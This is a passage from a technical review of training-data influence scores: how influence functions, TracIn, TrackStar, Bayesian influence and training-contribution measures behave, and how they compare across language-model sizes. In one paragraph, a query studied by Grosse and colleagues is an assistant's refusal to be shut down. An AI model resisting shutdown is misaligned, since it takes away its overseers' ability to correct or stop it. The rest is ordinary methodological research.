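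For TracIn, which multiplies gradient dot products by the learning rate, the factor of 100 can be correct. If both models take one very small training step at the same learning rate, the second model's prediction moves 100 times as far. If the second model's learning rate is 100 times smaller, the two models make identical predictions after every step, and their TracIn scores agree. Gradient dot products from two models are therefore hard to compare without the learning rates.

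The number of parameters can have the same effect as the units. If we replace $w$ with a sum of 100 parameters, so that $f=(w_1+\dots+w_{100})x$, the predictions needn't change, but every entry of the gradient is now $r$, and the dot product adds up 100 equal terms. Real large models aren't made by splitting up the parameters of small ones, and their individual gradient entries may well be smaller, so we can't tell from the parameter count alone whether the scores will rise or fall.

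### Damping

The exact influence function would settle the matter if anyone could compute it for a language model. In practice, as *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) explains, researchers replace the curvature with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version that is never negative, and add the damping constant $\lambda$:

$$I_\lambda(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^\top(G+\lambda\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1}\nabla L(z),$$

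where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and $\mathrm{Id}$ the identity matrix.

With $\lambda=1$, the score is $r_qr_z/(1+1)=0.50\,r_qr_z$ in the first one-parameter model and $100\,r_qr_z/(100+1)=0.99\,r_qr_z$ in the second. The models still make the same predictions from the same data, but one score is now almost twice the other. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that damping is equivalent to a penalty on the squared distance from the trained parameters. Moving the prediction by 1 requires moving $w$ by 1 but $v$ by only 0.1, so the penalty is a hundredth as large in the second model.

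Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to 0.1 times that layer's average curvature. This gives both models in the example a factor of 0.91, because the damping becomes 0.1 in one and 10 in the other. It doesn't fully correct the 100-parameter version, where the curvature is 100 in the direction in which all the parameters move together and zero in the other 99 directions. The average curvature is then 1, so the damping is 0.1 and the factor is 0.999.

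That gap is small, but damping can matter much more when the influence comes mainly from flat directions. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the same damping rule would cut the influence from 10.1 to about 1.7. If a larger model stores more of what it learns in flat directions, the same rule could shrink its scores more than a smaller model's.

### The curvature estimate

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of curvature estimate affects the accuracy of influence scores. They trained small networks on 8-by-8-pixel images of digits and retrained them on random halves of the data, about 5,000 times per setting. They checked how well the influence scores predicted the ranking of the results. Estimates closer to the true Hessian generally gave more accurate scores. EK-FAC beat its uncorrected predecessor, K-FAC, but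 did worse than methods that simplify less.

Hong and colleagues found that adding layers made every method less accurate and widened the gaps between methods, whereas making the layers wider had little effect. Of the accuracy lost by replacing the true Hessian with K-FAC, ignoring the curvature that links different layers accounted for 9% in networks of depth 1 and 26% at depth 8. The stage of training also mattered, as replacing the Hessian with its Gauss-Newton version accounted for 72% of the lost accuracy after 10 passes through the data but only 5% after 1,000. An estimator can therefore be accurate for a shallow, fully trained model but inaccurate for a deep, partly trained one. Hong and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for larger networks or transformers.

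The estimator may also differ between model sizes. To save memory, Grosse and colleagues added a further approximation within each layer for their largest models. They validated their language-model scores only at 810 million parameters, by correlating them with the response that influence functions approximate. Doubling every score would leave that correlation unchanged, so the test supports the scores' relative values much more than their magnitudes.

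### Length and layers

The loss on a text is a sum over its tokens, so longer texts tend to have larger gradients. The gradient of a text with 20 times as many tokens is 20 times as long if the tokens' gradients all point the same way, and about 4.5 times as long (the square root of 20) if they point in unrelated directions. Chang and colleagues needed to rescale their gradients for this reason. Grosse and colleagues cut all training text into sequences of 512 tokens, which removes most of the problem within one model. This works between models only if the models split words into tokens in the same way.

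A score also omits any influence that passes through parameters the method doesn't cover. EK-FAC, as used on these language models, covers only the multilayer perceptron layers, and TrackStar covers everything except the token embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers). The share of parameters left out can depend on model size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the embeddings hold about 31% of the parameters in a typical transformer with 12 layers and a width of 768, but about 2% in one with 40 layers and a width of 5,120.

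### The query's current loss

If a model already predicts the query well, further training can improve that prediction only slightly. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit has size $1-p$, which is 0.5 when $p=0.5$ and 0.01 when $p=0.99$. The log-probability could rise by 0.69 in the first case but only by 0.01 in the second. A larger model can therefore have lower influence scores because it predicts the answer better.

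Chang and colleagues found that the top-scoring passages for very common facts, those that appear at least 10,000 times in the corpus, state the fact less often than the top-scoring passages for moderately common facts. Ambiguous queries explain part of the drop, but they suspect that the model also learned these facts so early that their gradients were close to zero by the end of training.

Dividing the score by the query's loss turns the two gradients above into 0.72 and about 1.0, which are comparable again. However, the score then measures the fraction of the remaining loss that a text removes instead of the change in log-probability. Suppose a text lowers the query's loss from 1 to 0.95 in a small model and from 0.010 to 0.009 in a large one. The change in log-probability is 50 times smaller in the large model, but the fraction of the loss removed is twice as big (10% against 5%). Either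 could reasonably be called influence, so anyone who claims that influence grows has to specify which one they mean. The division also becomes unstable as the loss approaches zero, because it magnifies small errors in the score.

### Normalising by gradient length or self-influence

TrackStar rescales the gradients, which makes its scores cosines and greatly improves ranking. When Chang and colleagues searched their whole corpus for passages that state a given fact, ranking by the dot product of unscaled gradients gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.003, where 1 would mean that such a passage always came first. Rescaling raised it to 0.252. In the tail-patch test, the top passages raised the probability of the right answer by 1.95%, compared with 0.04% without rescaling. The second gain is surprising because rescaling removes the advantage of texts that change the model a lot. Chang and colleagues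 conclude that rescaling mostly removes noise.

But a cosine can't show whether influence has grown. If every gradient in a larger model were ten times as long and all the angles stayed the same, every dot product would be 100 times as large, but every cosine would be the same. In the one-parameter models, the cosine is always 1 or −1, however much the example matters.

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) rescales only the training example's side of the influence score. It addresses the problem that the top-scoring examples are often outliers or mislabelled, and that the same few come up for many queries. For one image classifier, the top five training images for each of 10,000 test images came from a set of only 4,869. One method divides the influence by the distance the example would move the parameters, and the other divides it by the square root of the example's self-influence,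 which is its influence on the model's prediction for that same example. With these rescaled scores, the set grew to 26,430 images on average.

Self-influence is the better divisor for comparing models. Dividing by the distance between parameters gives the model $10vx$ a score ten times as high as $wx$, even with the exact curvature, because that distance depends on units. Dividing by self-influence gives both models the same score. This score still depends on the query's gradient, but it discards how strongly the training example affects the model overall. Barshan and colleagues intended to discard that information. When they retrained a digit classifier without its top example, the parameters and losses changed about ten times as much for the example ranked highest by ordinary influence as for the one ranked highest by a relative score.

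### Influence without inverting the curvature

Bayesian influence functions replace the single trained model with a cloud of models around it. Parameters in the cloud get more weight if they fit the training data well and lie close to the trained ones. The influence of $z$ on $q$, with the sign arranged so that positive means helpful, is the covariance of their losses across the cloud:

$$I_{\text{Bayes}}(z,q)=\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(q,\theta)\big).$$

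To see why a covariance measures influence, suppose the cloud has just two models with equal weight. Their losses on $z$ are 1 and 3, and their losses on $q$ are 2 and 4, so the covariance is 1. Now give $z$ an extra weight of 0.1 in training. This multiplies the models' weights by $e^{-0.1}$ and $e^{-0.3}$, so after rescaling they are about 55% and 45%. The average loss on $q$ falls from 3 to 2.90, very close to the fall of $0.1\times1$ predicted from the covariance. It falls because the extra weight on $z$ favours the model that predicts $z$ better, which here also predicts $q$ better.

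Kreer and colleagues use noisy training steps to sample parameter settings near the trained ones, and record the losses. The method doesn't require inverting a curvature matrix, and it works on attention layers and on models that haven't finished training. In retraining tests on image classifiers with about 2 million parameters, it predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC.

The method still requires a choice of settings. The strength of the pull towards the trained parameters is part of the definition, and to first order it acts like damping, so the models $wx$ and $10vx$ can still get different scores. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose this strength or the method's temperature, which controls how closely the cloud has to fit the data. Their normalised version is a correlation, so it has the same drawback as a cosine.

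### Influence changes during training

The Bayesian version works on models that have not finished training, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) could follow influence throughout training in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They started with a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" helps the network with "sparrow" while it is learning the first distinction, because both are animals, but hurts once it is learning to tell mammals from birds.

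Leave-one-out retraining gave a similar pattern, so the change of sign isn't just an artifact of the estimator. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed an example only during a short window of training. This did the most damage when the example's estimated influence peaked in that window.

Their explanation is that a model in transition is spread between an old solution and a new one. This adds a term to the covariance:

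$$\pi_{\text{old}}\,\pi_{\text{new}}\,(\text{change in loss on }z)\,(\text{change in loss on }q),$$

where the two $\pi$s are the shares of the cloud in each solution. Their product is 0.25 halfway through the transition and 0.09 when the split is 90 to 10, so influence can peak in the middle. If the new solution improves the predictions for both texts, the term is positive. If it improves one and worsens the other, the term is negative. The argument treats training as idealised Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link to ordinary training remains a theoretical gap.

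Influence scores peaked and changed sign during the training of Pythia language models. Two models trained on the same number of tokens could therefore differ in influence simply because one has passed a transition and the other hasn't. Adding up scores over many checkpoints, as TracIn does, avoids relying on a single moment, but positive and negative scores can cancel out, so an example that had a strong influence at two different stages could end up with a total near zero.

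### Conditions for a fair comparison

To compare model sizes fairly, researchers should train the models on the same texts, in the same order and split into the same tokens. The number of texts matters because the estimated leave-one-out effect is the influence function divided by that number. Several runs per size would show how much of the difference between sizes is due to chance. Since influence changes during training, researchers should compare the models at several checkpoints, matched once by number of training tokens and once by loss on the query. If influence rises with size under one matching and falls under the other, size alone doesn't explain the change.

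Every model should also be tested on the same prompts with the same completions, and on the same candidate texts cut to the same length. The score should keep its magnitude, expressed as a change in the query's log-probability, and the query's loss should be reported beside it. The curvature approximation and the types of layer covered should be the same at every size, and the result should hold over a range of damping values. One check that needs little compute is to rescale the parameters of one model without changing its predictions and compute the scores again. If the scores change by as much as they differ between model sizes, the comparison isn't measuring influence.

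The scores need to be calibrated against real changes at every model size. This means training each model with and without some groups of texts and comparing the sizes of the predicted and actual effects. If the scores are twice the real effects in a small model and half the real effects in a large one, they could still correlate perfectly with the real effects within each model, but they would understate the growth in influence between the two models by a factor of four.

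Retraining large models this often is usually too expensive. Researchers can still compare which texts rank highest for each model without retraining, because multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number doesn't change their order.

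## Influence scores measured across model sizes

The clearest trend in the published measurements is that, as models get larger, the texts with the highest influence scores have more to do with the query's meaning. The scores themselves tend to get smaller, although training settings and estimators may explain part of that decrease.

### Texts that match the query's meaning

Grosse and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind. They used EK-FAC to score pretraining texts for four transformers with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries ranged from simple facts to code, arithmetic and role-play. Many of the answers came from a fine-tuned AI assistant larger than any of the four models. The scores therefore show which texts make such an answer more likely in a pretrained model, but not why the assistant gave it.

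In one query, a user asks for false information, claiming to have an illness that makes true statements read as false. The assistant replies that Justin Bieber is the prime minister of Canada and has made Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model, the 50 most influential texts all share keywords such as "Nickelback" with the query but have no deeper connection to it. For the largest model, the top 50 include political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

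Code and arithmetic gave similar results. One query is a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The code uses single letters instead of the usual variable names. One of the most influential texts for the smallest model just repeats the letters A, B and C, while one for the largest is a binary search in another programming language with ordinary names. Another query is a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. The smallest model's example is a legal text about the clips that hold up an elevator, while the largest model's example works out the average number of friends in a group of four girls.

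The improvement with model size depends on the query. When the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" is completed by "the Consumer Price Index", the example texts for both the smallest and largest models mention the index. Grosse and colleagues report that for simple facts, the 100 most influential texts often contain the necessary information at every model size. Small models seem to do worse mainly when a relevant text shares few words with the query.

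Even for the larger models, influential texts have to present the key phrases in the same order as the prompt and its completion. For "The first President of the United States was", completed by "George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mention the office before the name. Their wording varies more for the larger models, but influence still falls to nearly zero when the order is reversed. A sentence that puts Washington's name before his office states the same fact, so similar meaning isn't enough to make a text influential.

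Grosse and colleagues also tested whether influence carries over between languages. They took two English queries, the assistant's refusal to be shut down and a simple factual completion about water, and found the ten most influential English texts for each model. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same texts again. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries. The scores themselves rose with each step up in model size, which is also a sign of more abstract matching. But the test used only two queries, and the larger models may simply have learned more Korean and Turkish.

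### A count of texts that state the fact

Lists of top texts for chosen queries can't show how common the improvement is. Chang and colleagues counted how often it occurs, although only for facts. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same corpus in the same order, which removes several problems with comparing sizes. The final losses were 2.34, 1.99 and 1.77, respectively.

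The queries are 5,415 facts written as prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, TrackStar ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, of which 2.5 on average state the fact. The sentences that state the fact ranked higher in larger models and in models trained on more tokens. For about half of the queries, at least one of the top ten sentences in the 8-billion-parameter model stated the fact.

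The results from Chang and colleagues are good support for the trend that Grosse and colleagues found, because they come from a different company, corpus and estimator. They don't cover satire, code or translation. They do add evidence about facts, where Grosse and colleagues saw little difference between model sizes. Grosse and colleagues used well-known facts, whereas Chang and colleagues used a balance of common and rare facts and included a much smaller model.

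TrackStar compresses the gradients of every model to the same length. Increasing that length further barely improved the results for the two smaller models, but it still improved them for the largest. The compression therefore probably hides some of the largest model's advantage, and the true trend may be steeper.

Accuracy on the full set of 1.2 million facts from which the queries came also rose with model size, from 16.3% to 28.0% to 32.4%. Accuracy on individual facts doesn't seem to explain the trend, though, because the sentences that state a fact didn't rank higher when the largest model got that fact right. Their mean reciprocal rank was 0.358 for facts it got right and 0.379 for facts it got wrong.

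Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on texts that actually state a fact. The rankings are consistent with that, but they are based on estimated influence. Chang and colleagues used their tail-patch test to measure how much a text affects a model.

### The tail-patch test

The tail-patch test trains the finished model for one extra step on a single text. Chang and colleagues keep all the pretraining settings for that step and average the change in the right answer's probability over the top ten texts for each query, then over all queries. The test adds a text at the end of training, whereas leave-one-out retraining removes one from the whole run. It measures a real change in the model without approximating the curvature.

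In the largest model, sentences that state the fact being queried raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52% on average. The sentences that TrackStar ranked highest raised it by 0.90%, although many of them didn't state the fact. The gap remained with only the top sentence for each query (0.89% versus 1.90%), so it isn't due to averaging over ten sentences when few facts have that many stating them.

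A breakdown by whether the model already answers correctly makes the result easier to interpret:

| Sentences used for the extra step | Facts the model gets right | Facts the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that state the fact | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| Top sentences from keyword search (BM25) | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| Top sentences from TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |

For facts the model gets right, the sentences TrackStar retrieved had about 2.2 times the effect of sentences that state the fact, compared with only about 1.3 times for facts it gets wrong. A plausible explanation is that when a model already gets a fact right, training on another statement of it changes little. Sentences that state the fact would then appear to have little influence at the end of training, even if the model learned the fact from similar sentences earlier.

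The same table shows why tail-patch results from different model sizes need to be compared with care. All three kinds of sentence had a smaller effect on facts the model already gets right. A larger model gets more facts right, so its average tail-patch score could fall even if it learned as much as a smaller model from each text about an unfamiliar fact.

Texts that don't state the fact may still have an effect because they support a good guess. Chang and colleagues found that many of the top passages from the full training corpus do this. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answers Addis Ababa, and the top passage is about a professor also called Alemayehu. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage says he was born in Amsterdam. Overall, 62% of the top passages contain at least part of the answer's name, which may simply make the model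 more likely to produce that name.

For moderately common facts, which appear between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40% of the top-scoring passages state the fact. Another 40% match at least part of one of the names in it. Some of the rest are noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which comes from a podcast about comics. Even in the largest model, a high score is therefore weak evidence that a passage states the fact.

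### Concentration

It is much less clear whether a larger model draws on fewer texts. Grosse and colleagues looked at the 500 highest scores among more than 5 million texts for their 52-billion-parameter model. For most queries, these scores roughly follow a power law, so each time the score doubles, texts become rarer by the same factor. Very high scores are therefore rare, but far more common than under a bell curve.

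Average influence scores can be unreliable when the scores follow a power law. Grosse and colleagues report exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for three of their queries and conclude that the fitted distributions have an infinite standard deviation. That is correct if the exponent describes the density of the scores. But in their formula for the cumulative distribution, the same exponents would give a finite standard deviation, so the paper seems to mix two conventions. The tail is heavy under either convention, and a few texts can dominate a sample's average. Two samples of texts could therefore give different averages for the same model, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

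These measurements don't show that concentration grows with size. Grosse and colleagues found the power-law pattern in their smaller models too, but they reported the share of positive influence held by the top 1% of texts only for the 22-billion-parameter model. A useful comparison would give that share for the same queries and candidate texts at all four sizes.

### Lower scores in the largest model

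Grosse and colleagues print example texts with their scores for the smallest and largest models on five queries. The largest model's score is lower every time (the ratios are computed from the printed scores):

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading harmlessness against helpfulness | 0.681 | 0.126 | 5.4 |
| Measuring inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 | 2.2 |
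| Parody about the prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 | 27 |
| Word problem about clips | 0.411 | 0.081 | 5.1 |
| Binary search | 0.149 | 0.015 | 9.9 |

If the scores are right, individual texts have less influence on the larger model, at least for these queries. But Grosse and colleagues chose the examples in the table to illustrate differences in meaning, so they aren't a fair sample, and not all of the scores are the highest for their model. For the word problem, they skipped five texts for the small model and one for the large model. For binary search, they show the large model's third-ranked text.

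The highest score in the table, 2.570 for a text about Nickelback's Grammy nomination, also looks suspicious. It implies that one more copy of this text would make the entire parody about 13 times as probable, which seems unlikely for one short text in a huge corpus. If the estimator exaggerates the effect of shared rare words in small models, part of the fall in scores between the two sizes is due to error in the small model's scores.

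Part of the fall may also come from a lower loss on the queries in the large model, which the scores don't correct for.

### Distance to the final parameters

In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (August 2026), Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues cover more model sizes and avoid having to choose queries. They score a text by how far it moves the model towards the model's parameters at the end of training, and call this the text's contribution.

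Write $\theta_t$ for the parameters before training step $t$, $\theta^*$ for the final parameters and $\Delta_t$ for the change made at that step. The contribution of the batch $B_t$ is the fall in the squared distance to the end:

$$\text{Cont}(B_t)=\|\theta^*-\theta_t\|^2-\|\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\|^2=2\Delta_t^\top(\theta^*-\theta_t)-\|\Delta_t\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is large when the step points towards the final parameters. The second subtracts the squared length of the step, so a long step in the wrong direction has a negative contribution. To divide the total among the texts in a batch, Nishida and colleagues treat the step as a sum of smaller steps $\Delta_{t,k}$, one for each text $x_k$:

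$$\text{Cont}(x_k)=2\Delta_{t,k}^\top(\theta^*-\theta_t)-\Delta_{t,k}^\top\Delta_t.$$

Suppose a model's two parameters are now at (0, 0) and will be at (10, 0) when training ends. One text in the batch moves them by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), so the batch moves them to (1, 1). The squared distance to the final parameters falls from 100 to 82, so the batch contributes 18. The first text contributes $2\times10-1=19$ and the second $0-1=-1$. Nishida and colleagues call texts with a negative contribution "opponents".

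Nishida and colleagues applied the measure to six models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens from a deduplicated version of the Pile and has 154 public checkpoints. For every interval between checkpoints, the researchers sampled 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens that the model was trained on in that interval.

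The researchers had to make two approximations. They computed each text's gradient at the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on that text, and they assumed plain gradient descent, although the models were trained with an optimiser that adapts its step sizes to earlier batches. To check the first approximation, they retrained three short stretches of the 70-million-parameter model and saved a checkpoint at every step. The correlation between approximate and exact contributions was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. The check takes a lot of compute, and they didn't repeat it on the larger models.

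The average contribution tended to be smaller in larger models, but Nishida and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect the six models' different learning-rate schedules. In their formula, each text's step is its gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so halving the learning rate would halve every estimated contribution, even if the gradients and the path between checkpoints stayed the same.

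The definition causes another problem for comparing model sizes. The exact contributions of all the batches in a run add up to the squared distance between the initial and final parameters, because each step starts where the previous one ended. All six models took 143,000 steps, so a lower average contribution per batch would mean only that a model's parameters ended up closer to where they began.

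That distance depends on the units of the parameters. Suppose the parameters of the earlier models $wx$ and $10vx$ started at zero and ended at $w=2$ and $v=0.2$, so that both models compute $2x$. The squared distances would be 4 and 0.04, and the average contribution would be 100 times smaller in the second model. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the parameterisation and doesn't directly measure changes in behaviour. We therefore can't conclude from the fall with model size that texts have less effect on what larger models write.

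### When the data contribute

The changes within each run are more informative than the overall level. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around 40,000 steps and then declined. Opponents, the texts that pushed the model away from its final parameters, made up at most about 1% of texts for most of the first 70,000 steps but around 8–10% near the end, so smaller steps alone don't explain the late decline.

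The other sizes also had their highest average in the middle of training, except the 160-million-parameter model, which had one peak early and another late. The share of opponents rose towards the end of training in every model with at least 410 million parameters, although its level varied a lot between them.

Nishida and colleagues then tested whether difficult texts contribute more. They measured difficulty by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly, and used perplexities from the finished 12-billion-parameter model for all model sizes. They sorted the sampled texts into five equal groups by difficulty and rescaled the contributions within each interval. If difficulty made no difference, each group would account for 20% of the total. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the most difficult group's share rose to about 25% in the middle of training, while the easiest group's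 share fell to about 15%. The shares were more even early and late in training.

The 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models followed nearly the same pattern. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the most difficult texts also gained in the middle of training, but by less. In the two smallest models, they gained only towards the end.

The subject matter of the highest and lowest contributors changed in a similar way. Nishida and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sample 100 texts from each of 26 subject areas, then looked at the highest and lowest 5% of contributions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, texts on science and computing were common among the lowest contributors during the first half of training. Later, books and literature became more common among the lowest contributors, and science and computing became more common among the highest.

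In models with at least 410 million parameters, the lowest contributors changed in roughly the same way, though less sharply in the larger ones. In the two smallest models, science and computing instead became more common among the lowest contributors towards the end. The highest contributors followed no single pattern across the six sizes. The paper's main result, a shift from literature to science, therefore describes some models better than others.

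Nishida and colleagues suggest that these differences between sizes may arise because small models go through the same phases more slowly. The rise of science among the lowest contributors in the small models would then correspond to an early phase of the larger ones, and some of the differences could disappear if researchers matched the models by loss instead of by number of tokens.

Nishida and colleagues found the same broad patterns when they repeated the analysis on further training runs of models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, except in one run where training had failed. Changing the order of the data seemed to matter slightly more than changing the initial parameters. All of these models belong to closely related families and trained on the same corpus, so the patterns may not hold for other models or training data.

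The results also depend on where training ends. When Nishida and colleagues measured distance to the checkpoint at step 140,000 instead of the final one at 143,000, the ranking of texts in the 1.4-billion-parameter model barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.997. With the checkpoint at step 120,000, the correlation was 0.57, and with step 30,000 it was −0.55. The negative value is unsurprising because four of the five intervals they tested came after step 30,000, so a text that moved the model towards its final parameters would often move it away from its parameters at step 30,000.

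A text can also move a model towards its final parameters without helping with a particular output. Nishida and colleagues compared their measure with a TracIn-style score that used held-out texts from four subject areas as queries. The TracIn-style scores varied a lot with the choice of query and didn't consistently show the shift from literature to science. Their finding is therefore about progress along one training run, not the effect on a chosen output, which most other influence scores measure.

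### The same change in data at two scales

None of these scores measures how much a model's output would change if it trained on different data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this directly by training models of several sizes, up to 760 million parameters, on ten training sets. Six each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and four came from methods that select data for particular tasks. Smaller models trained on fewer tokens, following a standard rule for dividing computation between parameters and data.

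Khaddaj and colleagues trained models of each size on each of the ten training sets and recorded their loss on six test sets. They checked whether the training sets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss. The losses of the 57-million-parameter models generally correlated very well with those of the 760-million-parameter models, even though the small models used about 175 times less computation. On some multiple-choice tests the small models did no better than random guessing, but their losses still correlated with those of the large models.

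The losses of the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less computation, correlated well with those of the largest models on four of the test sets, but much less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. On individual test items, the 57-million-parameter models tracked the large models for most of HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but less well for SQuAD.

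These are real changes from retraining, so they come closest to the everyday meaning of influence. However, a high correlation between small and large models' losses doesn't show whether the effect of the data grows with model size. Suppose three training sets give a small model losses of 4.0, 3.8 and 3.6 and a large model losses of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8. The correlation is perfect, but switching from the worst training set to the best lowers the small model's loss by 0.4 and the large model's by only 0.2. The slope of a line fitted to the two sets of losses would be more useful than the correlation. The experiment also replaces entire training sets, so it can't isolate the effect of a single text.

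Khaddaj and colleagues studied the influence of single training examples on image classifiers. They scored training images with networks of different widths, using TRAK, a gradient-based estimator that treats the trained network as approximately linear. To test the scores, they trained the largest network on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they added up the scores of its images to predict the loss on a test image, then compared the predicted ranking of the subsets with the actual ranking.

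On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scores from the largest network gave an average rank correlation of 0.21, and scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller gave at least 0.19. The most helpful and most harmful images for a given test image also overlapped a great deal between sizes. Using a small network therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but even the best scores predicted the results of retraining poorly. Khaddaj and colleagues note that better estimators might reveal a larger difference.

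This seems to conflict with the language-model results, where the smallest and largest models had very different top texts for abstract queries, but the difference in tasks may explain it. Even a small image classifier can match a test image to training images that look like it, much as the small language model could match a query to texts that name the Consumer Price Index. Satire and disguised code require a model to recognise something that the words don't reveal.

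Khaddaj and colleagues also used influence estimates from language models with 125 million to 760 million parameters to choose training data for a new 760-million-parameter model. Every model's estimates led to better choices than random selection, but the advantage began to shrink once the model providing the estimates used only about a quarter of the new model's computation. By contrast, small and large models' results for entire training sets still largely agreed when their computation differed by a factor of 175.

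## Whether influence tracks capacity

A larger model can store more of its training data, so each text might influence it more. Mabrok and Zafari linked the influence of prompt tokens to capacity when they called their score a proxy for capacity, but the term can mean several things.

The simplest measure of capacity is parameter count. Effective degrees of freedom measure how flexibly a fitted model follows its data, and they can be far fewer than the parameters if training penalises large parameter values. Bits memorised measure how much information about particular training texts the trained model holds. Before training, a model already has all its parameters but has memorised zero bits.

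### Leverage in linear regression

In linear regression, influence and capacity have an exact relationship. Suppose there are $n$ observations, each with an outcome $y_i$ and a list of $p$ features $x_i$. The model predicts each outcome as a weighted sum of the features, and the $p$ weights are its parameters. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. If the matrix $X$ has one row of features per observation, the fitted values are

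$$\hat y=Py,\qquad P=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

The $i$-th diagonal entry of $P$ is the leverage of observation $i$, written $h_i$. If $y_i$ rises by 1 and the other outcomes stay the same, the model's prediction for that observation rises by $h_i$. The prediction does not depend on $y_i$ when $h_i = 0$ and always equals $y_i$ when $h_i = 1$.

The leverages add up to the trace of $P$, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Moving the first matrix in a product to the end doesn't change the trace, so

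$$\sum_i h_i=\operatorname{tr}\big(X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\big)=\operatorname{tr}\big((X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X\big)=\operatorname{tr}(I_p)=p,$$

provided that no feature is redundant. The mean leverage is therefore $p/n$. In the simplest case, a model with one parameter predicts the average outcome for everyone, and each observation has a leverage of $1/n$.

With 100 observations, the mean leverage is 0.1 for a model with 10 parameters and 0.5 for a model with 50. Adding parameters makes the average observation more influential on its own prediction. But if the model with 50 parameters has 500 observations, its mean leverage is also 0.1.

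### Removing an observation

Leverage describes what happens when an outcome changes. The leave-one-out effect requires removing the observation altogether, and there is a short way to work it out. Let $e=y-\hat y$ be the observation's residual, and let $m$ be the prediction for it from a model that never saw it. Now put the observation back, but with the outcome $m$ instead of $y$. The model already fits this point perfectly, so refitting changes nothing and the prediction is still $m$. Compared with the original data, only one outcome has changed, from $y$ to $m$, so the prediction must have moved by $h$ times that change:

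$$m-\hat y=h(m-y).$$

Substituting $y=\hat y+e$ and rearranging gives

$$\hat y-m=\frac{he}{1-h}.$$

The influence function gives only $he$ because it uses the curvature of the full data, including the observation itself. For a residual of 2 and a leverage of 0.1, the real shift is 0.22 and the estimate is 0.20, which is 10% too low. If the leverage is 0.5 instead, the real shift is 2 and the estimate is 1, which is 50% too low.

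Residuals also shrink as leverage rises, because a more flexible model fits its own data more closely. Suppose the noise in the outcomes has a standard deviation of 1 and the model can express the true relationship. The residual then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-h}$, which gives these typical shifts:

| Leverage | Real shift, $h/\sqrt{1-h}$ | First-order estimate, $h\sqrt{1-h}$ |
|---|---|---|
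| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 0.28 |

As leverage rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the real effect quadruples while the estimated effect falls. A larger model could therefore, in principle, have lower influence scores but larger real effects.

### Rescaled influence functions

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct the estimate by using the curvature of the loss on the data that remain once the example is removed. In linear regression and related models, they multiply each example's influence by $1/(1-h)$. The result is exact for removing one observation from a linear regression. They estimate the effect of removing a group by adding the corrected effects of its members.

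They tested the correction on logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. The tasks included telling dogs from fish in photographs, spam from ordinary email, and natural from artificial sounds. For each task, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted the model. The rescaled estimates usually matched the real changes closely, while ordinary influence functions typically underestimated them.

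The error depended on the ratio of parameters to data, much as the leverage formula suggests. On film reviews with 512 features each, the two estimates were similar when there were far more reviews than features. As Rubinstein and Hopkins cut the number of reviews, ordinary influence functions became much less accurate. The rescaled version stayed more accurate, although it was also off for some of the smaller samples.

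If all examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by about the same number, which explains why influence functions can rank examples well even when they underestimate the effects. But in a task of telling cats from dogs, the size of the error depended on how Rubinstein and Hopkins chose the images to remove, so the ordinary scores put some groups in the wrong order.

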